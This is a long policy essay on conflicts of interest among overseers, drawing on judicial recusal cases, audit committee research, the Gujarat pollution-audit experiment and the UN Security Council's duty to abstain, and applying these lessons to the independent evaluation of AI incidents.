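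The UN panel could follow the example of other scientific bodies. The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration in a searchable database, while the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a standing committee reviews declarations in confidence. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish full declarations and set up a committee with recusal rules. Recusals would do little to disrupt the panel's work, because a body of forty can usually spare one member from a chapter.

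Tucker and colleagues also accuse the panel of ignoring its own report's warning that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems. The report's claims about what AI can do rely heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them, such as benchmark scores and estimates of how fast the length of tasks that AI agents can complete is doubling.

This is a fair criticism of the report's method, though recusal would not solve the problem. Developers hold much of the best evidence, and the panel would know less if it refused to use it. The panel could instead state where each important figure came from and whether anyone without a stake had reproduced it. The critics also have a connection to the panel. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it, as the article discloses.

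### Military and national-security exemptions

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether a state or a company runs them. The UN General Assembly also limited its panel to non-military AI. If a military targeting system killed the wrong people, the AI Act would not require a report, and the incident would fall outside the panel's remit.

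The American state laws have no exemption as broad. California, New York and Illinois exclude lawful activity of the federal government from their definitions of catastrophic risk. But their definitions of an incident also include a loss of control that causes death or injury, whether or not it meets the definition of catastrophic risk. Read literally, the laws would require a company to report such a death even if the armed forces were using its model, though federal secrecy rules might well prevent it.

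The New York and Illinois laws also limit "person", and therefore "developer", to individuals and nongovernmental organisations. A government agency that trained its own frontier model would not have to report anything under either law.

The FRONTIER Act copies the exclusion for lawful federal activity. Moran's bill has no express military exemption and defines a developer as any "person or entity". It would require the Commerce Department to pass reports to congressional leaders and the chairs of the intelligence committees, so people outside the executive branch could learn of a military incident. But the department would decide which developers the law covered, and could exclude government agencies.

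## Judges who rule on their own recusal

AI laws contain few rules on when an assessor must withdraw. American federal judges have had such rules since 1792, when Congress provided for disqualifying a judge who had an interest in a case or had acted as a lawyer in it. These rules have been hard to apply because the judge whose impartiality is in doubt is usually the first to rule on the question, and sometimes the only one.

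### Fixed grounds and an open standard

The main federal statute on recusal, section 455 of title 28 of the United States Code, contains two tests. The first requires judges to withdraw on any of several fixed grounds, for example if they have a financial interest in one of the parties, worked on the case in an earlier job, have first-hand knowledge of disputed facts or have a close relative involved. The second is open-ended and covers any case in which a judge's "impartiality might reasonably be questioned".

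Outsiders can check whether many of the fixed grounds for recusal apply. Federal judges file annual reports of their investments and court records name the parties, so anyone with both can look for matches. Hume (2014) notes in *Deciding Not to Decide* that even a minimal stake requires a Supreme Court justice to withdraw, which avoids any argument about how many shares it takes to sway a judge. A fixed ground also shows judges how to avoid having to withdraw. Chief Justice John Roberts had been sitting out cases involving the drug company Pfizer because he owned its shares. He sold them in 2010 and could then hear two such cases.

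Checking a judge's investments for conflicts still takes some work, because a financial disclosure report may list only a parent company. For example, critics faulted Justice Samuel Alito for hearing a case involving the broadcaster ABC when his disclosure form listed shares in its owner, Disney.

No record can settle the open test in the same way. *Federal Judicial Disqualification* (Buhai, 2011) describes how Justice Antonin Scalia went duck hunting in 2004 with Vice President Dick Cheney, an old friend, three weeks after the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case at Cheney's request. Scalia flew there free on Cheney's government jet. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, asked Scalia to withdraw. Scalia did not deny the trip, so the only question was what a reasonable observer would think of it. He decided that question himself and refused to withdraw, writing that the country was in deep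 trouble if people could reasonably think a justice "can be bought so cheap".

The first version of section 455, passed in 1948, openly left recusal to the judge's own opinion. It required judges to withdraw when a connection to a party made it improper "in his opinion" to sit. Congress replaced that wording in 1974 with the present test, which is meant to be objective, but still left the judge in question to apply it.

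### Who rules on the motion

*Judicial Recusal Reform* (Menendez and Samuels, 2016), a report for the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, found that trial judges in 29 states ruled on motions for their own recusal. Justices of the highest court did the same in 35 states, and in most of those no other state judge could review their decisions. A litigant could still ask the U.S. Supreme Court to do so, but it takes very few cases.

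Nobody reviews the recusal decisions of Supreme Court justices. In November 2023 the court adopted its first written code of conduct, which repeats the open test for recusal but leaves each justice to apply that test and creates no body to enforce the code. Johnson (2026) writes in *Supreme Court recusals stop music case in its tracks, strike warning note* that the justices still "largely police themselves".

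Roberts defended this arrangement in 2011. He argued that if the justices reviewed each other's recusal decisions, the court could affect the outcome of a case by selecting who takes part. That is a serious worry on a court of nine people whose views are well known. But it applies to review by fellow justices, and a panel of retired judges, for instance, would have less reason to care about the outcome.

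### Caperton v. Massey

In 2002 a West Virginia jury ordered the coal company A.T. Massey to pay $50 million to Hugh Caperton, a smaller mine owner, and his companies. Massey was preparing to appeal to the state's highest court, which had a seat up for election in 2004. Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, spent about $3 million supporting Brent Benjamin, who won the seat. Caperton asked Benjamin to withdraw from the appeal. Benjamin refused and in 2007 joined a 3–2 majority that threw out the award.

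The court agreed to hear the case again, and this time two other justices withdrew. One had gone on holiday with Blankenship on the French Riviera while the case was pending, and the other had publicly criticised Blankenship's role in the election. Benjamin again refused to withdraw and, as acting chief justice, chose the two substitutes. Massey won 3–2 once more. Benjamin said of Blankenship's support that "it doesn't change the way I believe".

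In 2009 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Benjamin should have withdrawn. Section 455 binds only federal judges, so the Court relied on the Constitution's guarantee of due process. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, held that there was a "serious risk of actual bias" because someone with a stake in the case had a significant and disproportionate influence in putting Benjamin on the court, though Kennedy did not find that Benjamin was biased.

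The best argument for also having an open standard is that a simple check for shareholdings would have missed Benjamin's conflict, since nothing suggested that he owned shares in Massey. Roberts raised the strongest objection in his dissent, which listed 40 questions that the majority had left unanswered, beginning with how much money is too much.

The West Virginia court heard the case a third time, without Benjamin, and ruled for Massey again. Recusal therefore did not restore Caperton's award in that court, but Caperton had much less reason to distrust the judges who made the court's final ruling.

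Menendez and Samuels point out that the Supreme Court never considered whether Benjamin should have ruled on the motion himself. But Kennedy wrote that choosing the judge in one's own case raises fears similar to those raised by judging it oneself. By that reasoning, an AI developer that selects its own evaluator has dealt with only part of its conflict of interest.

### The bias blind spot

Benjamin may well have been sincere. In 2002 the psychologists Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross introduced the term "bias blind spot" for people's tendency to see bias more readily in others than in themselves. Their survey respondents rated themselves less prone to various biases than the average American. In a follow-up study, participants who had rated themselves better than average generally insisted that their ratings were accurate, even after reading how the tendency to rate oneself that way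 could have affected their answers.

Judges also seem to overrate themselves. Menendez and Samuels cite a survey of 155 federal magistrate judges, of whom 87.7% believed that higher courts overturned their rulings less often than the average magistrate's. In another survey, more than 97% of administrative law judges, who decide cases within federal agencies, placed themselves in the better half of their profession at avoiding bias, and none placed themselves in the bottom quarter.

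These surveys measured what judges think of themselves in general, and a judge considering a specific recusal motion might be more careful. But judges are supposed to withdraw without being asked, so granting a motion can mean admitting that they should have withdrawn already, which puts pressure on them to deny it.

Other research cited by Menendez and Samuels found that people regard their own connection to an issue as a source of useful knowledge, and other people's connections as a source of bias. This complicates Vermeule's point that those with a stake in a question tend to know the most about it. They may know the most and also be biased, and they are badly placed to tell how much of their confidence comes from knowledge and how much from bias. The same applies to an AI company's staff who feel that knowing a model well makes them the best judges of what it did.

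### How often judges withdraw

In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* found that more than 100 federal judges had failed to withdraw from over 600 cases despite financial conflicts, mainly shareholdings, even though the fixed grounds for recusal ought to be the easiest to follow. *Supreme Court Can't Take up Copyright Case* (Hicks, 2026) explains that the newspaper used a database of judges' financial disclosures built by the Free Law Project, a nonprofit. In 2022 Congress required the courts to put these disclosures online.

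The count does not show that shares influenced any ruling, and some of the judges may have overlooked what they owned. But the conflicts went uncorrected until outsiders compared the records. A rule that outsiders can check is of limited use if nobody checks or the records are hard to get.

Appeals provide another check. Buhai collected 1,080 cases from 1980 to 2007 in which a federal appeals court reviewed a trial judge's refusal to withdraw. The appeals courts overturned 8.1% of the refusals. The rate ranged from 0% in one appeals court to 21% in another, which suggests that courts interpret the open standard differently, though Buhai ran no statistical tests.

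| Reason given for recusal | Refusals overturned on appeal |
|---|---|
| The law barred the judge from the case | 19.2% |
| Personal relationship with a lawyer in the case | 16.2% |
| General bias against a party | 7.7% |
| Racial bias against a party | 4.0% |
| Earlier rulings against the party | 3.1% |

Challenges succeeded most often when they rested on a legal bar or a documented relationship, and least often when they were complaints about losing. The overall success rate of 8.1% could mean that trial judges usually rule correctly, or that appeals courts defer to them too much, since many overturn a refusal to withdraw only if the judge abused their discretion. Buhai had no data on judges who withdrew or on refusals that nobody appealed, so the study cannot show how often judges sit when they should not.

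An experiment described in Thorley (2019), *Essays on Courts, Randomization, and Experiments*, comes closer to answering that. Researchers searched for new civil cases in Wisconsin in which one of the lawyers had given at least $200 to the judge's election campaign, and used 60 of them. In 28 of these, chosen at random, a judicial-integrity project at Fordham University sent the judge a letter pointing out the donation and asking the judge to withdraw. In the other 32, the judge got no letter.

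The letter had no detectable effect on recusal. The rate was 3.5% with the letter and 3.2% without it, after weighting for each case's chance of selection. But about 32% of the judges who got the letter disclosed the donation in the court record, and none of the others did. The researchers also followed 210 similar cases outside the experiment and found no disclosures.

The other side's lawyer didn't ask for a new judge in any of the 60 cases, including the eight in which the judge disclosed the donation. Reformers often hope that disclosure will prompt such requests. Thorley thinks lawyers don't ask because they expect the judge to refuse and know they will have to appear before the same judge again. Texas lawyers advise each other to file a recusal motion only when their grounds are strong enough to win.

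The experiment was small and could have missed a moderate effect on recusal. Also, under Wisconsin's rules, a lawful campaign donation does not by itself require a judge to withdraw, so the judges who stayed were not breaking them. Their failure to disclose donations is harder to excuse, because under the same rules judges should disclose anything they believe the parties might consider relevant to recusal. The researchers started a second experiment in Texas but stopped it after some judges reported the letters to court administrators and may have discussed them with each other.

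No one can order a Supreme Court justice to withdraw from a case. Hume looked for patterns in when justices did so, using 73,811 entries from 1946 to 2010, one for each justice in each case. Justices withdrew 2.1% of the time. The estimated rate was 1.2% when neither side was a business and 2.8% when both were, which suggests that justices were paying attention to their investments.

However, the rate fell from 1.6% to 0.8% in cases where lower courts had disagreed about the law, which are also the most likely to split the justices. Justices near the court's ideological centre, whose votes might decide a case, were also less likely to withdraw. Hume could not see which justices had conflicts in which cases, so these are only correlations, and the divisive cases may have involved fewer conflicts. If they did not, some justices were considering how much their vote mattered, which is not part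 of the test in section 455.

### When too few judges are left

Justices have a respectable reason to stay on in close cases. A trial court can pass a case to another judge, but the Supreme Court has no substitutes. If one justice withdraws and the other eight split evenly, the lower court's ruling stands and the Supreme Court sets no precedent. Judges also have what they call a duty to sit, an obligation to hear the cases that come to them. Congress meant the 1974 reform to override this duty where a judge's impartiality was in reasonable doubt, but several justices have continued to invoke it.

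The risk of a tie is smaller than this argument implies. According to research cited by Hume, recusals led to a tie less than 6% of the time when a tie was possible. But that figure may be low partly because justices choose not to recuse themselves when they expect a close vote.

Recusals can also leave the court without a quorum, which is rarer and worse. On 19 October 2026 the Supreme Court announced that it could not consider *BMG Rights Management v. Vetter*, a dispute over whether a songwriter who reclaims the American rights to a song also regains them abroad. Four of the nine justices had withdrawn, and the court needs six to act. They gave no reasons, but Hicks reports that all four have book deals with Penguin Random House, whose parent company, the German group Bertelsmann, also owns BMG. The court also lacked a quorum in May 2025 in *Baker v. Coates*, when five justices withdrew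 from a case in which Bertelsmann was a defendant.

In both cases, the lower court's ruling stood by default under federal law. This hurt BMG, which had lost in the lower courts and wanted a hearing, but in *Baker v. Coates* it protected Bertelsmann, which had won. The law professor Steve Vladeck argues that Bertelsmann is now effectively exempt from Supreme Court review in many of its cases. The company did not have to plan this, because the justices were following the rules on conflicts of interest and the default then applied.

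In 1943 four recusals left the Supreme Court without a quorum in a major antitrust case against the Aluminum Company of America. Congress solved the problem by authorising a federal appeals court to act as the court of last resort. It would be simpler for justices to have fewer conflicts. Shareholdings accounted for 27 of their 82 recusals in the court's last term, and the Free Law Project has recommended barring federal judges from owning individual stocks.

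If every available judge has the same conflict and no fallback exists, the rule of necessity lets conflicted judges decide. The Supreme Court applied it in *United States v. Will* (1980), when federal judges sued over Congress's decision to block their pay rises. Every federal judge had a stake in the result, so the justices in effect ruled on their own pay. They sided with the judges for two of the four years in dispute and with Congress for the other two.

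The rule is easier to abuse when the shortage of judges is artificial. Wisconsin's constitution does not allow anyone to replace a supreme court justice who withdraws, and Menendez and Samuels say that the conflict between recusal and the duty to sit almost always ends with the challenged justice hearing the case. Withdrawal can be just as bad. In 2011 a majority of Wisconsin's justices withdrew from a disciplinary case against a colleague, David Prosser, whom another justice had accused of choking her. Prosser denied it. Without substitutes, the court could not form a quorum to consider the charges, which worked in Prosser's favour.

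A similar shortage could arise in AI evaluation if everyone with ties to the developers withdrew from judging an incident and nobody had arranged substitutes.

### Taking the decision away from the challenged judge

Menendez and Samuels recommend that a challenged trial judge either grant the recusal motion or send it to another judge. Utah already does this. The main objection is that litigants would file motions to cause delay or get rid of a judge who had ruled against them, as the Post Office tried to do in the Horizon litigation. Utah's rule discourages this by requiring sworn facts and a certificate of good faith. It also sets a 21-day limit, normally allows only one motion per case and lets the court punish abuse.

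A second judge isn't always much more independent than the first. Judges may be reluctant to embarrass a colleague, and Thorley notes that in states with judicial elections, the reviewing judge has usually taken campaign money too. On Texas's highest court, a justice who does not withdraw must let the rest of the court decide. This is better than letting justices judge themselves, but it creates the risk Roberts described. A Louisiana justice has sued colleagues, alleging that they improperly removed him from a case.

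Requiring written reasons is much less burdensome. When a Supreme Court justice withdraws, the only explanation is usually a note that the justice "took no part" in the case. Scalia's memorandum about the duck hunt did not persuade his critics, but it gave them an argument to examine, and later judges could compare their own situations to his. Hume suggests that the justices' usual silence keeps them free to treat similar conflicts differently. Written reasons alone would not have removed Scalia from the case, since nobody had the power to overrule his decision.

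Substitute judges work best when nobody can choose them for a particular case. Florida fills a gap on its supreme court from a fixed rotation of the chief judges of its appeals courts, skipping the court that the case came from. In many other states the chief justice picks the replacement, and in five the governor can, even though the state may be a party to the case. A rotation would have prevented Benjamin from selecting two substitutes in *Caperton*. But it cannot remove a bias that all the candidates share. Bam (2015) points out in *Recusal Failure* that an elected judge's replacement must worry about the voters too.

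Another option is to make recusal automatic when a donation to the judge exceeds a set amount, but litigants can exploit a rule that they can trigger themselves. Utah requires recusal if a lawyer in the case has given the judge more than $50. Thorley heard in interviews that lawyers in such states at least consider donating to judges they want to avoid.

Seventeen states let each side reject one trial judge without giving a reason, provided it acts early. This spares lawyers from accusing a judge they will meet again. The rule can also be abused, as in 2010, when California prosecutors used it to boycott judges they considered too lenient. Thorley proposes letting a side reject a judge only when the judge has received donations above a certain amount from the other side. Court staff would disclose the donations, so the system would not rely on judges to report them.

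That version would suit AI incidents better than an unrestricted strike. With so few qualified evaluators, a developer that could reject any one of them would probably reject the strictest. Under Thorley's rule, an organisation harmed by an AI system could reject an assessor with financial ties to the developer, but the developer could not reject anyone because of those ties.

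## Audit committees and auditors paid by the companies they check

Financial auditors are less independent than judges, who earn the same salary whichever side wins. The company whose accounts an auditor checks pays the auditor's fee and can hire another auditor the next year. Investors still rely on the auditor's opinion on whether the accounts follow the rules.

In 2002 the United States moved the choice of auditor from company executives to directors with no other financial ties to the company. The many studies of such directors are hard to interpret. An experiment in India, in which the audited companies neither chose nor paid their auditors, produced much clearer results.

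### What changed after Enron

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom went bankrupt amid revelations of accounting fraud. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed too. Section 301 of the act covers the audit committee, a group of directors who oversee a company's accounts and the outside audit.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, put section 301 into effect with a rule explained in its *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* (2003). Every member of a listed company's audit committee must be independent. The committee appoints the auditor, sets its pay and oversees its work, and the auditor reports directly to the committee. The committee must also give employees a way to complain anonymously about the accounts, and it can hire its own lawyers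 and other advisers.

The eCFR's *Listing standards relating to audit committees* bars stock exchanges from listing a company that does not comply with its requirements.

Executives can therefore no longer underfund the audit or dismiss an auditor who asks awkward questions. The company still pays for the audit, but under the U.S. Code the audit committee decides how much is appropriate.

However, the committee's members still sit on the company's board, and they may have approved the strategy whose success the accounts are supposed to show. If the auditor finds a fraud, shareholders will want to know why the directors missed it.

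### Who counts as independent

The SEC's rule bars audit committee members from taking any consulting, advisory or other fee from the company, apart from their pay as directors. They also may not be affiliates of the company or of a subsidiary, which broadly means controlling it or being controlled by it.

The test for fees also covers indirect payments. It rules out a director whose spouse takes consulting fees from the company, or whose law firm advises it. But it does not cover ordinary commercial dealings, so a director whose bank only lends to the company can pass. It also does not cover payments to most relatives. The SEC left further restrictions on such ties to the stock exchanges, which already had some and were planning more.

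Neither test covers friendship. Section 301 would not bar a director from the audit committee for going on holiday with the chief executive, as one of the judges in the *Caperton* case did, although an exchange's rules or a cautious board might.

Leaving friendship out makes the rule easier to check, as with the fixed grounds for a judge's recusal. But most studies of audit committees define independence in much the same way as the act, so they would count a committee of the chief executive's friends as independent. This could make real independence look less useful than it is.

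### What the studies of audit committees found

Researchers can't observe honest accounting directly, so they use indirect measures. Some count frauds or restatements, which are corrections to published accounts. Others look for earnings management, which means adjusting the accounts to make profits look smoother or better than they were. They often estimate it from abnormal accruals, the part of a company's non-cash revenues and expenses that a statistical model does not predict. Earnings management is often legal, so less of it does not necessarily mean less fraud.

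Pomeroy and Thornton (2008), in *Meta-analysis and the Accounting Literature*, found that the choice of quality measure explained about half of the variation in results between studies of audit committee independence. They did not produce an overall effect size because the studies defined quality too inconsistently and nobody had replicated them.

They did find that independent committees improved the audit more than they improved the accounts. Their examples of a better audit are fewer resignations by auditors and fewer formal warnings that the company might not survive. But an auditor who never challenged the company would also have little reason to resign or issue warnings.

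Pomeroy and Thornton also point out that an independent committee can make the accounts look worse by finding errors that the company then has to correct. A study that counts restatements would record the correction as a failure. Counts of AI incidents have the same problem, because a developer that searches its logs thoroughly may report more incidents than one that doesn't look.

Later reviews were more favourable. *Audit committee effectiveness, audit quality and earnings management* (Inaam and Khamoussi, 2016) combined 58 studies and found less earnings management at companies with more independent audit committees. Earnings management was also lower where committees were larger, had more expertise or met more often, so independence was only one of several features linked to it. The summary gives the direction of these relationships but not their size.

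The largest review, *Board Independence and Corporate Misconduct* (2019) by Neville, Byron and colleagues, combined 135 studies of a broader range of misconduct, including accounting fraud, price-fixing and breaches of regulations. The studies covered nearly 80,000 firms in more than 20 countries, according to White's *Study: Board Independence Protects Firms from Corporate Misconduct*, an article published by Lehigh University, where two of the researchers work.

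Neville and colleagues compared an independent audit committee, an independent board, and having different people as chief executive and chair. The independent audit committee had the strongest association with less misconduct. That association held regardless of how corrupt the country was, while the other two seemed to do much less good where corruption was common.

Lehigh's accounts of the study describe the size of the effect only by comparison. A co-author wrote for the Lehigh College of Business that the association between board independence and misconduct was about twice as large as the one other researchers had found between board independence and company performance. The link with performance is often quite weak, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Shades of Gray in Board Independence* (2016), so an association twice as large may still be small. The comparison also concerns the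 whole board, so it does not give a size for the audit committee's effect.

### Romano's objection

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, thought that Congress passed section 301 without good evidence for it. *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (Romano 2005) collected 16 studies of audit committees. Ten found no benefit from making every member independent, and one had inconsistent results. The other five found a benefit, but Romano considered three of those unreliable because of flaws in their methods.

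The count is less one-sided than it looks, because four of the ten studies that found no benefit measured company performance or productivity, and improving those was not the main reason for the rule. Of the remaining twelve studies, six found no benefit, five found one and one was inconsistent. If Romano is right about the three flawed studies, only two that found a benefit remain, against six that did not. That is still a poor basis for a national rule, but it does not prove that the rule does nothing. A study can also miss a real effect if the effect is small or the misconduct is rare.

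Romano's argument is stronger against the act's specific requirement that every member of the audit committee be independent. Even if having a majority of independent directors does some good, replacing the last insider may not do more. A few studies found that having a financial expert on the committee mattered more than complete independence. Yet Congress made complete independence compulsory and only required companies to disclose whether they had an expert. Romano wanted the act's governance rules to become optional, so that companies could choose what suited them.

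Expertise matters at least as much in AI. A safety committee with no ties to the developer could pass an independence test like section 301's and still miss most of what went wrong if none of its members knew enough to question the developer's technical staff.

### Why the correlations are hard to interpret

Well-run companies may be both more likely to appoint independent directors and less likely to commit fraud. If so, companies with independent directors would have less fraud even if those directors did nothing to prevent it. Romano calls this self-selection and argues that it would weaken the case for a mandate, because forcing a badly run company to change its committee would not make it well run.

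Selection can also make independent directors look worse than they are. A company may appoint them after a scandal to reassure investors, and if more of its past misconduct then comes to light, independence will seem linked to misconduct. Some studies try to separate cause from effect, for instance by checking whether companies that restated their accounts were also worse managed in other ways, but this requires a good measure of management quality.

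The later reviews had far more data than Romano and could detect smaller associations. But if most of the underlying studies share the same selection problem, combining them makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

The mandate has made the question harder to answer in the United States. Since 2004, US rules have required nearly all large listed companies to have a fully independent audit committee, so few companies without one remain for comparison. Researchers can compare companies before and after the rule, but Sarbanes-Oxley made many other changes at the same time, such as creating a board to oversee auditors and requiring executives to certify the accounts.

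The evidence therefore suggests that companies with independent audit committees have somewhat less misconduct, and that the committees may be part of the reason. This evidence alone does not justify requiring such committees, but a government might still want to require them because investors are more likely to trust accounts checked by an auditor the executives did not choose.

### The experiment in Gujarat

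Random assignment avoids the selection problem. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat and used random assignment to test a reform of environmental audits.

Since 1996, rules in Gujarat had required industrial plants with a high potential for pollution to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The rules already contained safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for filing false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

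The safeguards did not work. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Many auditors therefore probably skipped some of the measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

The researchers studied 473 plants, most of them textile factories, in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half to a new system, which ran in 2009 and 2010 and made four changes.

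1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of being paid by the plant.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

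The other plants kept hiring and paying their own auditors. Towards the end of the second year, the researchers sent the same colleges to recheck a sample of these plants too, without telling the auditors in advance. This let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements at the same plants.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for suspended particles, a form of air pollution, but the rechecks found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the rechecks. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

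The new system reduced such false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Roughly 30% of plants in each group did not submit an audit in a given year, which could have distorted the comparison. When Duflo and colleagues adjusted for this, the reduction was still 19 points.

Some firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit when it was working under the new one. The result therefore can't be explained by better auditors volunteering for the new system. These auditors evidently knew how to measure pollution, and they reported it more truthfully when their pay did not depend on pleasing the plant and somebody might check their work.

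Duflo and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved with a client. The Gujarat auditors were at least partly able to stay impartial when their incentives changed, which is encouraging for anyone who worries about unconscious bias. However, much of the false reporting in Gujarat was probably deliberate, and a reviewer who sincerely sees things the client's way might respond less to a bonus for accuracy.

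### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, and these readings varied widely. For one common measure of organic pollution in water, a drop of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre at plants whose waste water received no further treatment elsewhere. The legal limit was 30 milligrams per litre.

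This result is less secure than the one on false reports, because it depends partly on a few plants in the comparison group with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction fell to 0.14 or 0.11 standard deviations, depending on the cap. They argue that the high readings were genuine, since those plants had a record of breaking the rules.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Most of the improvement from truthful auditing came from the dirtiest plants, where the regulator was most likely to act on an honest report. The regulator usually threatened to close plants that exceeded the limit more than tenfold, or cut off their electricity, but it rarely did this to plants only slightly over.

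An honest finding from an outside evaluator such as METR may change little if no one is prepared to delay an AI model's release or stop a test.

Duflo and colleagues estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, mostly from cleaner air and water. They describe these figures as far from definitive. The experiment also lasted only two years, and in a permanent system the people doing the rechecks might start to collude with the auditors.

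### Which part of the reform worked

The Gujarat experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together and the sample was too small to test each one separately. It therefore doesn't prove that paying auditors from a central pool is enough.

When the accuracy bonus began in the second year, the pollution levels that auditors reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations compared with the other group. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so another change that year could have contributed. Rechecks also seemed to make auditors more careful at plants outside the new system once they realised that somebody might visit those too.

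Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. A central pool would do little if plants could still choose their auditor, because they would look for a lenient one. Random assignment would do little if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking measurements. A higher fee without rechecks would let auditors keep more money for the same false report.

### Independence of the overseer and of the payer

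Section 301 made the people who oversee the auditor more independent of the executives, but left the company paying the auditor. The Gujarat experiment instead made the auditor's income independent of the company being audited.

| System | Who chooses the auditor | Whose money pays the fee | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, ordinary system | The plant | The plant's | The state regulator, with little scrutiny |
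| Gujarat, experiment | Researchers, at random | A central pool's | Engineering colleges, which repeated 20% of readings |
| Listed American companies | Independent directors | The company's | The audit committee and a national oversight board |

In Gujarat's ordinary system, the regulator was independent of the plants, received every audit report and could strike off dishonest auditors. Auditors still filed false reports, because the plants paid them and the regulator barely looked at what they filed. An independent overseer is not much use if it does not check the work and the audited company controls the auditor's next job.

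American audit committees are in a better position than the Gujarat regulator was, because they oversee the auditor's work and also control its reappointment. But a strict auditor can still lose a client if the committee sides with the executives. A large fee can also tempt an auditor to go easy on a client. Sarbanes-Oxley banned auditors from selling their clients many other services, such as designing their financial software, because Congress feared that the extra income would make auditors lenient. A meta-analysis, *Non-audit service fees and financial reporting quality*, later found that higher fees for such services were associated with poorer financial reporting, though the studies it combined differed considerably.

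Duflo and colleagues also cite a study of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake. Like the audit committee evidence, this is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the experiment.

The same distinction applies to AI companies, where a safety committee like OpenAI's can be independent while outside evaluators still depend on developers for money or access. Dependence on access is harder to fix, because a central pool could pay evaluators but could not give them the transcripts.

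Random assignment would also be harder for AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and more wanted to join than it could use. Far fewer organisations can investigate a frontier AI model, and a new investigator would need time to learn how the developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know a client is expensive, which would probably suit AI better than assigning a new one at random for every incident.

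Rechecking works best when there is something definite to measure. A second team can take another sample of wastewater from the same outlet, and it could rerun some AI tests in much the same way. It would be harder for that team to settle whether an incident was serious or what caused it. It could only draw its own conclusion from the same evidence, and if the two teams disagreed, that would not show which was wrong. Paying evaluators according to how well they agreed might even encourage them to guess the other team's conclusion.

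The pool would also need funding. The researchers in Gujarat raised the money for their experiment, so it did not test a permanent source. A compulsory levy on developers, like the charges that fund the regulators in New York and Illinois, seems the most practical option, as long as each company's contribution does not depend on what its evaluator finds.

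## The duty to abstain in Article 27(3) of the UN Charter

The pollution regulator in Gujarat could strike off a dishonest auditor, but nobody has that kind of authority over the members of the UN Security Council, who often have a stake in the conflicts they vote on. The UN Charter has a recusal rule for them, the obligatory abstention in Article 27(3). Members often obeyed it in the UN's first years but have ignored it almost completely since.

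Ten of the Council's fifteen members serve two-year terms. The other five (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent and hold a veto. Article 27(3) creates both the veto and the exception to it. A substantive decision needs nine votes, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", but in some decisions "a party to a dispute shall abstain from voting". The exception dates from the original Charter. The United Nations' *Article 27*, a record of the Council's early practice, gives the same wording in an earlier text that required only seven votes.

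*In Hindsight*, published by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, sets out four conditions that must all hold for the duty to apply.

1. The decision is substantive. Procedural decisions, such as putting an item on the agenda, are outside the rule and outside the veto.
2. The decision falls under Chapter VI of the Charter, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, or under Article 52(3), on settling local disputes through regional organisations.
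3. There is a dispute.
4. A member of the Council is a party to it.

The duty binds elected members too, but it matters much less for them, because no elected member can defeat a draft alone.

### The bargain at Yalta

The second condition excludes Chapter VII, under which the Council can impose sanctions or authorise force. During the Charter negotiations, the United States and Britain argued that no state should judge its own case, and that a party should abstain even when the Council was considering coercion. The Soviet Union opposed any such limit on the veto. The three powers compromised at Yalta in February 1945 by keeping the duty to abstain only for peaceful settlement.

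Smaller states opposed the veto at the San Francisco conference later that year. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) describes how Tom Connally, an American senator, told them they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but would have to add that they had torn up the Charter. Connally then tore up a copy of the draft.

There was a serious argument for exempting Chapter VII. Enforcement might require the permanent members' own troops, and the conference's sponsors said these states could not be expected to act on a decision they had not agreed to. Ordering military action against a great power could also start the kind of war the Council was supposed to prevent.

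But this is an odd kind of recusal, because it covers only part of the Council's work on a dispute. A permanent member that invades its neighbour must abstain when the Council votes on recommending talks, but it can vote on sanctions. A judge who owns shares in one of the litigants must stay out of the whole case, including the award of damages.

### The early years

In February 1946 the Council took up a complaint about British and French troops in Syria and Lebanon. Its president ruled that a dispute existed. Britain and France objected to the ruling but abstained anyway, and France said it had meant to set an example.

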